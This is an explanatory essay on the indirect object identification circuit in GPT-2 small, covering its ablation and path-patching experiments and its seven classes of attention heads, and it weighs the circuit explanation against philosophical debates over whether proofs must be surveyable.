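# The indirect object identification circuit as a test of surveyable explanation

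## The sentence task and the parts of GPT-2 small

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the task of finishing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name of the person who receives the drink. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, nearly always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's attention heads, which are small components that carry information from one word to another. They sorted the heads into seven classes by function and summarised the process in three steps: find the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

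Anyone can hold those three steps in mind, but opinion was divided from the start on whether knowing them, and which heads carry out each one, amounts to understanding how GPT-2 small completes the sentence. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called the result perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model, then listed what nobody yet knew about it, including how the model encodes the position of a name. The Redwood team's companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object identification*, distinguishes having the right list of parts from knowing what information each part passes on, and a researcher could have the list without that knowledge.

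The team also deliberately chose a crisp, algorithmic task that they expected to be able to explain, which is why the companion post calls the work "streetlight interpretability". Success on such an easy case would be little evidence that the approach works more widely, but failure would be more informative because most of what language models do is probably messier. This choice also makes IOI a fair place to ask about the value of a surveyable explanation, one that a person can take in whole and check step by step.

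### The prompts

Each prompt has two parts. The first introduces two people, and in the second one of them (the subject) gives something to the other (the indirect object). The prompt stops just before the final name. Four positions have labels:

> When Mary (IO) and John (S1) went to the store, John (S2) gave a drink to (END)

IO is the indirect object's name, S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject's name, and END is the last word of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

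Wang and colleagues generated prompts by randomly filling 15 templates. They drew the names from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a short hand-made list of common words. Each template comes in two orders. The subject's name comes first in one (BABA, with B for the subject), and the indirect object's name comes first in the other (ABBA, as in the Mary and John sentence). The order matters because a model tested only on BABA prompts could get every answer right by repeating the second name. In most templates, people go to a place, work there, or find something there, and one hands an object to the other. In two, they have a long argument and then one says something to the other.

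### What happens between the prompt and the prediction

GPT-2 small first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo* for TransformerLens, a software library for looking inside such models, uses a close variant of the Mary and John sentence in which the gift is a bottle of milk. That prompt has 16 tokens, one for each of its 15 words and one for the comma, not counting a start marker that the demo puts in front. Every name, place and object in the IOI prompts is a single token, so that two prompts from the same template line up position by position.

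The model then turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers that encodes both the token and its position in the sequence. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream, and describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Because the layers only add, the final vector at a position is the sum of the starting vector and everything the components added there. This lets researchers ask what a single component contributed.

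GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP (multi-layer perceptron), for a total of 144 heads. Researchers number both layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

An attention head moves information between positions. At each position *i* it computes three vectors from the residual stream, a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, each of 64 numbers. It compares the query at *i* with the key at every position *j* up to and including *i*, and converts the scores into weights that sum to 1:

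*a<sub>ij</sub>* = exp(*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>* / 8) / Σ<sub>*m* ≤ *i*</sub> exp(*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>m</sub>* / 8)

(The 8 is the square root of 64 and keeps the scores in a workable range.) If the weight from END to "Mary" is large, researchers say the head "attends" to Mary from END. The head then forms the weighted sum of the values, Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *a<sub>ij</sub>v<sub>j</sub>*, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys, which determine where the information comes from, are separate from the values and output matrix, which determine what information the head adds. A head that copies whatever it attends to will produce "Mary" or "John" depending only on its attention weights, so an earlier head can change the answer just by changing the later head's query.

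An MLP layer works on each position separately, so it can transform what is already there but cannot bring Mary's name from the IO position to END. Only attention heads can do that, which is why Wang and colleagues built their circuit out of heads and let the MLPs run as usual. When they switched off the MLP layers one at a time, only the first made a big difference. When they switched off the other eleven together, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. The circuit's 26 heads therefore rely on those eleven layers, whose part in the task the paper leaves to future research.

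After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at END and multiplies it by a matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. To get probabilities, it takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of these exponentials.

### How well GPT-2 small does the task

On the milk prompt, TransformerLens reports a logit of 18.09 for "Mary", which comes to a probability of 70%, and 15.35 for "John", or 4.5%. "The" is slightly ahead of "John", and "them" is just behind. The measure that nearly all the IOI research uses is the logit difference, the score of the correct name minus the score of the other name, here 2.74. It fixes the ratio of the two probabilities:

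p(IO) / p(S) = e<sup>logit(IO) − logit(S)</sup>

e<sup>2.74</sup> is about 15, as is 70 divided by 4.5. Anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out, so the logit difference measures the choice between Mary and John, separately from whether a name should come next at all rather than "the" or "them". The difference still includes GPT-2 small's standing preferences for particular names. For example, the final layer adds about 1 to John's logit relative to Mary's, whatever the sentence. The demo balances these preferences by using every pair of names in both roles.

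Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts. Since e<sup>3.56</sup> is about 35, the correct name is typically about 35 times as probable as the other, but the ratio varies widely between prompts. The eight prompts in the TransformerLens demo have almost the same mean, 3.55, but individual values range from 1.72 to 5.77, which correspond to ratios of about 6 and 320. In the companion post, the team reports a standard deviation of around 40% and admits to having no good hypotheses to explain it. They suspected that slightly different circuits serve different templates, and that the one they had found was the most active across the whole set.

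The paper gives two more baselines. GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, but the correct name's mean probability is only 49%. Both can be true because the first figure compares only the two names. At odds of 35 to 1, the wrong name gets one or two per cent, so about half of the probability goes to other words.

The two-name result replicates on new prompts. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture on their own IOI prompts and found accuracies between 98.9 and 99.8%. Accuracy was lower on a stricter test by Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026). In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, they let GPT-2 small write its most probable continuation and counted a success only if the first word was the right name. It succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts. The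 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues has no figure for this test, and its 99.3% comes from an easier one, though Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe their result as within the range it reported. Most of the failures were on prompts in which the gift was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts and on only 7.5% of the rest. The sample is small, but the failure rate for keys was at least 75% in all five random draws of prompts that they tried.

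GPT-2 small sometimes favors the wrong name even in the two-name comparison, and the errors cluster around certain names. In the blog post *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, ronakrm ran the model on every possible BABA prompt, about 9 million in total, and found that it favored the wrong name in 1.348%, or roughly 125,000 prompts. When Lisa is the subject and Katie is the indirect object, the mean logit difference is 0.02, so on average the model barely favors either name.

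This matters for the three-step explanation even before anyone examines the model's internals. A rule that drops the repeated name and outputs the other should work as well for Lisa and Katie as for John and Mary, and keys play no part in it. At best, then, the three steps describe what GPT-2 small does on most prompts, and we need something else to identify where it goes wrong.

### Switching parts off

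A circuit is usually defined as a part of the model's network of components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the aim of work like the IOI study as finding a minimal set of components that suffices to reproduce the behaviour. To test such a claim, researchers switch off everything outside the circuit, which they call ablation or knockout, and check whether the model still produces the behaviour. Wang and colleagues ablate heads at particular positions, so a head can stay on at S2 and be off at END. Their circuit keeps 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

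A head always outputs some vector, so to turn a head off, the experimenter has to replace its output with another vector. The simplest choice is zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a head's usual output as a constant background, so deleting it could disturb computations that have nothing to do with names. The team found that this method, called zero ablation, gave noisy results.

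*Interpretability in the Wild* uses mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Averaging removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. If a head outputs Mary on one prompt and Tom on another, its average no longer identifies the name, but it may still indicate that the output is a name.

The result depends on the reference set, and the team first made the mistake of averaging over the IOI prompts themselves. According to the companion post, some name occurs twice in every IOI prompt, so the average still contained the fact that a name was repeated, though not which one. When the team ablated the heads that detect the repetition, there was almost no effect. If they had taken this result at face value, they would have dropped the second of the three steps from the explanation.

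The team solved this with a second set of prompts, called ABC prompts, that use three unrelated names, such as "Then, Anna and Tom went to the store. Peter gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer. Averaging over these prompts removes the repetition entirely. The team also took each average within a single template, because the fifth word may be a verb in one template and a name in another, and mixing templates would have blurred the grammar they wanted to keep.

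This choice limits what the circuit can explain, because an ablated head still supplies everything that IOI and ABC prompts have in common, such as the signal that a person's name is due after "gave a drink to". The 26 heads account for the choice between two names while the other heads continue to supply this shared information through their averaged outputs.

A third kind of ablation, resampling, replaces a head's output with its output on a different prompt. The replacement is a vector the head actually produces, whereas an average of many outputs may resemble none of them. Wang and colleagues used resampling to find the heads. They ran the model on an IOI prompt, replaced one head's output with its output on the matching ABC prompt, and recorded how far the logit difference fell.

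## What makes an explanation surveyable

Experiments of this kind give researchers a number for every head they switch off, but 144 numbers are not yet an explanation, because a person has to be able to follow an explanation. Philosophers of mathematics call a proof that a person can follow "surveyable", and they have argued for decades about what that requires. Applying the word to circuits extends it beyond mathematics. Writers on interpretability have related terms, such as legibility. *The endgame for mechanistic interpretability* describes legibility, meaning explanations that humans find intelligible, as one possible goal for the field.

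### Wittgenstein's remark

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that "a mathematical proof must be surveyable" in the manuscripts that became *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. Mühlhölzer (2006), in *A mathematical proof must be surveyable*, argues that Wittgenstein meant only that people must be able to reproduce a proof with certainty, the way they reproduce a picture. When someone copies it out, everyone can tell whether the copy is the same proof. Floyd (2023), in *“Surveyability” in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, quotes Mühlhölzer's comment that this purely formal sense "has nothing to do with understanding". She illustrates it with a row of ten strokes next to a row of eleven. Hardly anyone can see which is longer without counting, because people can take in only about four objects at a glance. If we write the numbers as 10 and 11, the difference is obvious.

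According to Mühlhölzer, Wittgenstein used the remark against attempts to found mathematics on logic or set theory. The proofs in those systems are too long to survey, so it is hard to say what makes two of them the same proof. Mathematicians can make them surveyable, but only with concepts from outside those systems. Researchers do something similar when they make a circuit surveyable. The label "name mover head", one of the seven classes, is not in GPT-2 small's weights. Wang and colleagues added it, and it amounts to a claim about what a head does, which needs its own evidence.

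Another reading makes surveyability a condition for using the word "proof". People must be able to agree, just by looking, on whether a pattern of symbols has the structure that a proof needs. If they had to run an experiment to find out, they would be doing something other than proving. This is doubtful as a description of how mathematicians talk. But Wittgenstein may have cared less about how people know a theorem is true than about what they do with the proof afterwards. On this view, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Philosophy of Computer Science*, he wanted proofs to be graspable because mathematicians use them to set norms for later work.

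A circuit diagram passes both tests easily. Anyone can copy 26 labelled boxes and the arrows between them, and two people will soon agree on whether the copies match. Passing them does not show that someone who has the diagram understands the model. The more demanding sense of "surveyable" comes from a dispute about colouring maps.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Francis Guthrie proposed it in 1852, and in 1879 Alfred Kempe published what looked like a proof. *The Crucial Role of Proof* (Womack, 1993) explains Kempe's method. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. He showed that it must contain a region with two, three, four or five neighbours. He then tried to show that in each case an even smaller map would also need five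 colours, which is a contradiction. The argument works for two, three and four neighbours but fails for five. Kempe's proof was short enough for any mathematician to survey, yet the error came to light only eleven years later, when P. J. Heawood pointed it out in 1890.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken solved the problem in 1976. They kept Kempe's plan but replaced his four cases with 1,478, which they checked by computer. The program ran for more than 1,200 hours, and a single case could have 199,291 colourings. They estimated that a careful person could check in a month or two that every map must contain at least one of the cases. Nobody could check by hand that each case leads to a contradiction, so the referees used a second program for that part. Appel and Haken admitted that the length of the calculation and the use of a computer dismayed colleagues who had not followed the earlier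 work.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem meant changing the meaning of "proof". He held that a proof convinces people, that mathematicians can survey it, and that it can be rewritten in a formal system of logic. The four-colour proof convinces people, and most mathematicians believe that a formal version exists, but nobody could read the whole proof in a lifetime. Mathematicians accept its crucial lemma because they trust the machine and the program on empirical grounds. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem through experience and that an experiment fills a gap in its proof.

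He compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary genius on Mars who justifies difficult steps with the words "proof too long, but I have verified it". Other Martian mathematicians trust Simon, so they build on his results and write "Simon says" in place of a derivation.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. People want proofs to be surveyable so that they can check that they are correct, but an argument that nobody can survey may still be a good proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, quote his comparison with ordinary mathematics, where a good mathematician's complicated proof is not a proof in some new sense just because I cannot follow it. On this view surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader and the reader's tools. Pencil and paper, slide rules and log tables all extended what mathematicians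 could survey, and Teller thought the computer did the same.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought that relying on experience was nothing new. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one can arrange them in 50 pairs that each sum to 101, which gives 5,050. Even here, they argued, one has to trust that the method is sound, that one carried it out correctly, and that one got the answer one reports.

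Womack also defends the computer proof. She argues that people have more reason to trust computers than Simon because they know how computers work but have no idea how Simon does. GPT-2 small falls between the two. It runs on a computer, and anyone can look up every number in it, but someone who knows them all may still have as little idea of why it prefers "Mary" as the Martians have of how Simon finds his proofs.

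This debate is troubled partly because Tymoczko used "survey" in two senses. As Secco and Pereira point out, he sometimes meant taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes going through it step by step. They recommend Bassler's distinction between local surveyability, the capacity to verify each step, and global surveyability, the capacity to grasp that the steps together are enough to prove the theorem. The closest equivalents for an explanation of a model are checkability and overview. An explanation is checkable if a person can go through it and confirm each step, and it gives an overview if a person can hold all of it in mind at once.

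The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem can be summarised briefly, even though nobody can check it by hand. The strategy is to assume a smallest map that needs five colours, list configurations of which it must contain at least one, and show that it cannot contain any of them. Mathematicians have since verified the whole proof with a proof assistant, a program that tests each inference against fixed logical rules. The verification gives more reason to trust the result, but the original calculation is no easier to take in.

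### Checking without understanding

People often check every step of a proof and still feel that they have missed the point. Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that some people say they understand a proof as soon as they are convinced that each step is correct, but that most also want to know why the steps come in one order rather than another.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, illustrates the difference with two proofs of the same theorem. Both 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² are sums of two squares, and so is their product, 65 = 7² + 4². The same is true of any two such sums, and school algebra is enough to prove it:

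(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)²

Anyone can multiply out both sides and confirm that they match, but it remains mysterious why those particular combinations work. The second proof uses complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i*² = −1. Multiplying *a* + *bi* by *a* − *bi* gives *a*² + *b*², which mathematicians call the norm of *a* + *bi*. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so multiplying two norms gives another norm, which is again a sum of two squares.

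The mathematician William Thurston, whom Avigad quotes, thought the four-colour controversy was about this difference. In his view, people already knew the theorem was true and wanted to understand why, and the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof.

In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris argue that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it, which the checker has not done. They represent the plan as a tree. At the top is the intention to prove the theorem, which branches into more specific intentions and finally into single inferences. One of their examples is a proof that *n*² + 3*n* is even for every whole number *n*. The plan is to show this for even *n*, then for odd *n*, and then combine the two results. A reader who understands the proof can recover this tree and reproduce the reasoning that led from each intention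 to the ones below it.

The three-step summary of the IOI circuit looks like the top of such a tree, with one large task branching into three smaller ones. But a proof has an author who chose the plan. Training adjusted GPT-2 small's weights to make it better at predicting text, and nobody decided that some heads should detect repeated names so that others could use the result. Researchers can still ask what each head contributes to the right answer, but with no author's reasons to recover, they have to infer the plan from the model's behaviour and may make it look tidier than it is.

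### The gap between the explanation and the model

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), Zachary Lipton discusses a stricter standard, which he calls simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can contemplate the whole model at once. Lipton adds that the person should be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time, so his standard requires that a person can both view the model as a whole and check its calculations.

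GPT-2 small's computation is far too long for a person to survey. The weight matrices in its 12 layers hold about 85 million numbers, and the model multiplies by each of them once per token, so the 16 tokens of the milk prompt take about 1.4 billion multiplications. A person doing one per second for eight hours a day would need about 130 years. Even a single head at a single position takes nearly 200,000 multiplications, or about a week at the same pace.

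A person can survey a description of the 26 heads and what each one does, but not the arithmetic of GPT-2 small or even of those heads alone. This is a weaker requirement than Lipton's simulatability, because a person only has to hold the description in mind. But the description is separate from the model and may not match it, a problem that simulatability avoids.

If a proof is valid and its premises are true, a reader who surveys it correctly needs nothing else to know that the conclusion is true. A reader can survey the three-step summary just as carefully and confirm that its steps lead from the Mary and John sentence to "Mary", without learning whether GPT-2 small follows the same steps. On BABA prompts, the rule "repeat the second name" gives the same answers and is even easier to survey.

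Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term "explanatory faithfulness" for how well an explanation fits a model. In the IOI research, "faithfulness" refers more narrowly to how closely the circuit's performance matches the full model's. An explanation can be easy to grasp but fit the model badly. For example, the Redwood team's first averaging method suggested a simpler two-step explanation that was false.

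Checking a step in a circuit requires intervening on the model and measuring what changes. Tymoczko complained that an experiment filled one gap in the four-colour proof, but every link in a circuit explanation rests on experiments that a computer runs. If Teller is right that tools extend what people can survey, the explanation is still checkable, since anyone with the model and a suitable software library can repeat the interventions.

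However, it is harder to know when to stop checking. Floyd discusses a passage in which Wittgenstein asks whether a multiplication would really be more certain if twenty people went over it. At some point the checking has to end, or it no longer counts as calculating. Repeating an ablation on the same prompts is as pointless as the twentieth check, because the numbers will be the same. But a person who has confirmed a step on every prompt in one set can still be wrong about new prompts, as the failures on "the keys" showed.

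### The sense of understanding

People often judge whether they have understood something by how it feels. Avigad writes that the second proof of the two-squares theorem typically gives its readers an "aha" moment, and that even experts get a warm feeling from it. That proof is correct, but people can have the same feeling about a wrong explanation, as Kempe's readers presumably did between 1879 and 1890. The feeling is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is true.

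J. D. Trout's *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) traces the feeling of understanding to overconfidence and hindsight, neither of which depends on whether the explanation is accurate. Hindsight makes an outcome seem obvious to people who already know it. This is a particular danger with IOI, because everyone who reads the three steps already knows that the answer is "Mary", and many would describe their own way of finding it similarly. The steps may therefore seem right because they describe how a person would solve the puzzle, which is not evidence that GPT-2 small solves it that way.

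In the same year, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments on what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how a device works and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because trying to explain the device showed people that they couldn't explain it as well as they had thought.

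Readers of the IOI work can try the same exercise. They can easily repeat that the model "drops" the name that occurs twice, but it is much harder to say what the heads that detect the repetition pass to the heads that copy a name, and in what form. Some of this was still on Nanda's list of open questions.

Avigad thinks a theory of mathematical understanding should be a theory of abilities, and abilities are easier to test than feelings. Someone who knows the three steps can predict which of two names GPT-2 small will prefer on almost any IOI prompt, though not exceptions such as Lisa and Katie. But they cannot predict the effect of switching off head 9.6 without knowing which heads carry out each step.

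## How 26 attention heads became seven classes and three steps

Wang and colleagues used an intervention called path patching to find the heads behind each step, working backwards from the model's output. They looked first for heads that directly change the scores of the two names, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on back to the words of the prompt. They then studied where those heads attend and designed tests of what they do. Locating a head and establishing its function require different evidence, and there is less evidence about function towards the start of the prompt.

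### Path patching

Suppose someone runs GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentence but replaces the output of head 7.9 with its output on an ABC prompt, in which no name occurs twice. If the logit difference falls, there are two possible reasons. Head 7.9 may write something about the names straight into the final vector, or it may change what a later head does. Path patching separates the two by letting the change travel along chosen routes only. To measure the effect of 7.9 (the sender) on the query of head 9.9 (the receiver), the experimenter runs the model four times:

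1. Run the ABC prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the IOI prompt and store the output of every head.
3. Run the IOI prompt again with 7.9's output from the ABC run, while holding every other head at its stored IOI output. Record the query that 9.9 would now compute.
4. Run the IOI prompt one last time with the recorded query in 9.9. Let everything after that compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

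Because the third run holds the other heads fixed, the change cannot reach 9.9 through another head, such as 8.6. It can still pass through the MLPs, which the run recomputes, so a "direct" effect in this research means an effect that bypasses other attention heads. The team averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

*The Same But Different* (2024), a comparison of language models trained in different languages, calls path patching the most widely accepted technique in the field, but adds that the technique alone only identifies important heads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues at Redwood generalised the method in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), and they too treated what the located parts compute as a separate question. They also warn that an average can hide a large effect on a few inputs, and that such an effect may mean the model handles those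 inputs by a different mechanism. Prompts about Lisa and Katie are natural candidates for such inputs, but the 2022 experiments averaged over the whole set of prompts.

### The heads that write the answer

The team first patched the path from each head at END to the final vector. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally favour the right name. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so these heads normally work against the right name.

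Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 attend strongly from END to the indirect object, with an average weight of 0.59. The team guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to, and therefore called them name mover heads. On 500 prompts, the more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81.

This is still only a correlation on IOI prompts, so the team also tested the heads' weights. They took the vector at a name's position after the first MLP layer and passed it through the head's value and output matrices, as if the head were attending only to that name. They converted the result into logits and checked whether the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in the vocabulary. The share of successes over 1,000 samples is the head's copy score. All three name movers scored above 95%, and the average head scored below 20%. "Name mover"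 is the best-supported label in the circuit, because the intervention, the attention weights and the matrices are all evidence for the same function. But the copy score shows only what a name mover does with a name it attends to, not why it attends to Mary.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 behave the same way, except that they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to. When the team reversed the sign of these heads' matrices, the heads' copy score was 98%, against 12% for an average head. The team called them negative name mover heads and speculated that they help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes, but did not test this idea.

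### How the name movers avoid John

A name mover's choice between Mary and John depends on its query at END and on the keys at the two names. The team searched only for heads that affect the query, because they reasoned that Mary's name comes too early in the prompt for its key to contain much about the task. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

Path patching into the name movers' queries picked out four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When the researchers patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers named these four the S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce the name movers' attention to the subject. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly from END to the second "John", with an average attention weight of 0.51.

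The team found that the S-inhibition heads pass on two kinds of information. One is the identity of the repeated name, which they called the token signal. The other is the position of its first mention, the position signal. An ordinary IOI prompt contains both, so they wrote altered prompts to separate them. For the Mary and John sentence, the alterations would look like this:

- "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a drink to" keeps the positions but replaces the names with unrelated ones.
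- "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" keeps the repeated name but moves its first mention to where Mary's was.
- "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" changes both the repeated name and its position.

They ran the model on an altered prompt, took the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, and inserted them into a run on the original prompt. By combining the alterations they got six conditions, with these mean logit differences:

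| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted (the other name) | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Inverting the position signal alone makes the model assign John a higher logit than Mary. Inverting the token signal alone halves the logit difference but leaves Mary ahead. Inverting both gives John a lead almost as large as Mary's original one, because the name movers now attend to the first "John" and copy it.

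The two effects roughly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 *S*<sub>pos</sub> + 0.99 *S*<sub>tok</sub>

*S*<sub>pos</sub> is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one. *S*<sub>tok</sub> is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted one. All six measurements are slightly above the formula's values, by 0.14 to 0.45. By this estimate, position counts for more than twice as much as the name.

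The position signal seems to depend on the distance between the two mentions of the subject. When the team used S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the mentions, the logit difference changed only from 3.56 to 3.57. They admit that they do not fully know what either signal is.

The model excludes the duplicated name mostly by using information about its position in the sentence, regardless of which name is there. The step "Remove all names that are duplicated" in the three-step summary describes the outcome fairly, but it is misleading about the method because a reader will probably imagine the model removing "John" by name.

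### Where the position signal comes from

The S-inhibition heads hardly need to attend to the first "John" if information about its position is already available at the second. The team therefore looked for heads that write to the second "John" and affect the values the S-inhibition heads read there. They found four and grouped them by where the heads attend.

Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which the team called duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". This is the usual pattern of induction heads, which researchers had already found in other models. Induction heads continue repeated sequences. If a text contains "John went" and then "John" again, an induction head attends to "went" and raises its probability as the next word.

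To do this, the induction head at the second "John" must locate "went", which it can do only if another head has recorded there that the preceding word was "John". The team patched routes into the induction heads' keys at "went" and found two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, which attend mainly to the preceding word.

The team tested these roles outside the IOI task by scoring the attention of all 144 heads on sequences of 100 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to the earlier copy of the current token. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 were the top two for attending to the preceding token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern, and among the 20 heads that contributed most to predicting the next token. Since the tokens were random, these heads evidently respond to repetition in general, not just to repeated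 names.

The team then tested whether the position signal starts with the duplicate token and induction heads. They replaced the outputs of both classes with outputs from prompts in which the positions differed. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. When they changed the repeated name but kept the positions, the fall was less than 8% as large. So these heads supply the position signal but hardly any of the token signal. The S-inhibition heads may read the name directly from the second "John", since they attend to it. The team patched the two classes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributes.

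The team found three more heads by looking for effects on the S-inhibition heads' keys, which help determine where those heads attend. Head 0.10 attends to the first "John" but also to words in between, so the team called it a "fuzzy" duplicate token head. They called heads 5.8 and 5.9 fuzzy induction heads. Head 5.8 gives "went" less than a tenth of its attention, though only the start marker gets more. The team hypothesized that these three heads strengthen the position signal.

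The last class, the backup name mover heads, consists of eight heads that take over copying the correct name when the team knocks out heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0.

### The sentence from start to finish

The experiments ran from the output to the input, the reverse of the order in which the model computes. At "went", heads 2.2 and 4.11 record that the preceding word was "John". At the second "John", heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John", and heads 5.5 and 6.9 use the record to attend to "went". These four heads add information about where the first "John" is.

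At "to", the last word of the prompt, the four S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy the information about position, along with some about the name. This changes the queries of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, so those heads attend more to "Mary" than to "John" and raise the logit for "Mary". Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, though it stays above the logit for "John".

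Someone who knows this version can answer questions that the three-step summary leaves open. For example, they can predict that changing the order of the names in the S-inhibition heads' source prompt will do more damage than changing the names themselves. But they have to remember 15 heads and five positions, not counting the fuzzy and backup heads.

### What put each head in its class

The head-by-head list in the paper's appendix gives the following classes:

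| Class | Heads | Main reason for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Directly raise the right name's logit, and copy names |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Directly lower the right name's logit |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Change the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | Affect the S-inhibition heads, and attend from S2 to S1 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | Affect the S-inhibition heads, and attend from S2 to the word after S1 |
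| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Affect the induction heads' keys, and attend to the preceding word |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Directly affect the logits once the name movers are off |

These add up to 26, but the abstracts that Wang and colleagues published for a NeurIPS workshop in 2022 and for ICLR in 2023 both give 28 heads in seven classes. A third previous token head, 2.9, may account for one of the two missing heads, but not both. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) cites the 2023 version of the paper for three such heads, including 2.9.

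The classes are defined by different criteria. Name movers are grouped by what they do to the output, duplicate token heads by where they attend, and backup heads by what they do when the name movers are knocked out. A head can meet more than one of these criteria. After the team knocked out the name movers, some S-inhibition heads also had a positive direct effect on the logits, as backup heads do. The team left these heads in their existing class and kept as backups the eight unassigned heads whose effect was above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary.

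Later researchers have made the criteria more explicit but not uniform. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) counts a head as a name mover if it directly affects the output and has a copy score above 10%. It uses the 2022 test of token and position signals for S-inhibition heads. Heads that feed the S-inhibition heads count as induction or duplicate token heads if they score above average on the matching attention pattern, and the researchers then confirm the label by eye. Calling a head a "duplicate token head" is therefore a weaker claim than calling it a "name mover head", although both appear as the same kind of box in a diagram.

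There is good evidence that the S-inhibition heads have the effect their label describes. Patching them moves the name movers' attention in the predicted direction, and the six conditions show that their output can even reverse the model's preference. The team could not explain the heads' own attention to the second "John". They found no head with a significant direct effect on the S-inhibition queries, and the three fuzzy heads are only part of what shapes the keys. They suspected that many components each contribute a little, which is hard to trace one head at a time.

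Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly validated the duplicate token and induction labels. Tests on random sequences show where these heads attend, and patching shows that their combined output matters. The team ran out of time to check whether the duplicate token heads' weights match a token with its earlier copy and pass on the position of that copy. They also omitted a similar analysis of the induction heads' weights.

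The induction heads raise a further problem, because their job in the circuit differs from their usual one. An induction head normally raises the probability of the word it attends to. Here that word would be "went", which doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. In this circuit, the heads' output has to indicate where the first "John" is, and the team did not investigate how it does so. A reader who knows that 5.5 is an induction head therefore knows where it attends, but not how it contributes to this task.

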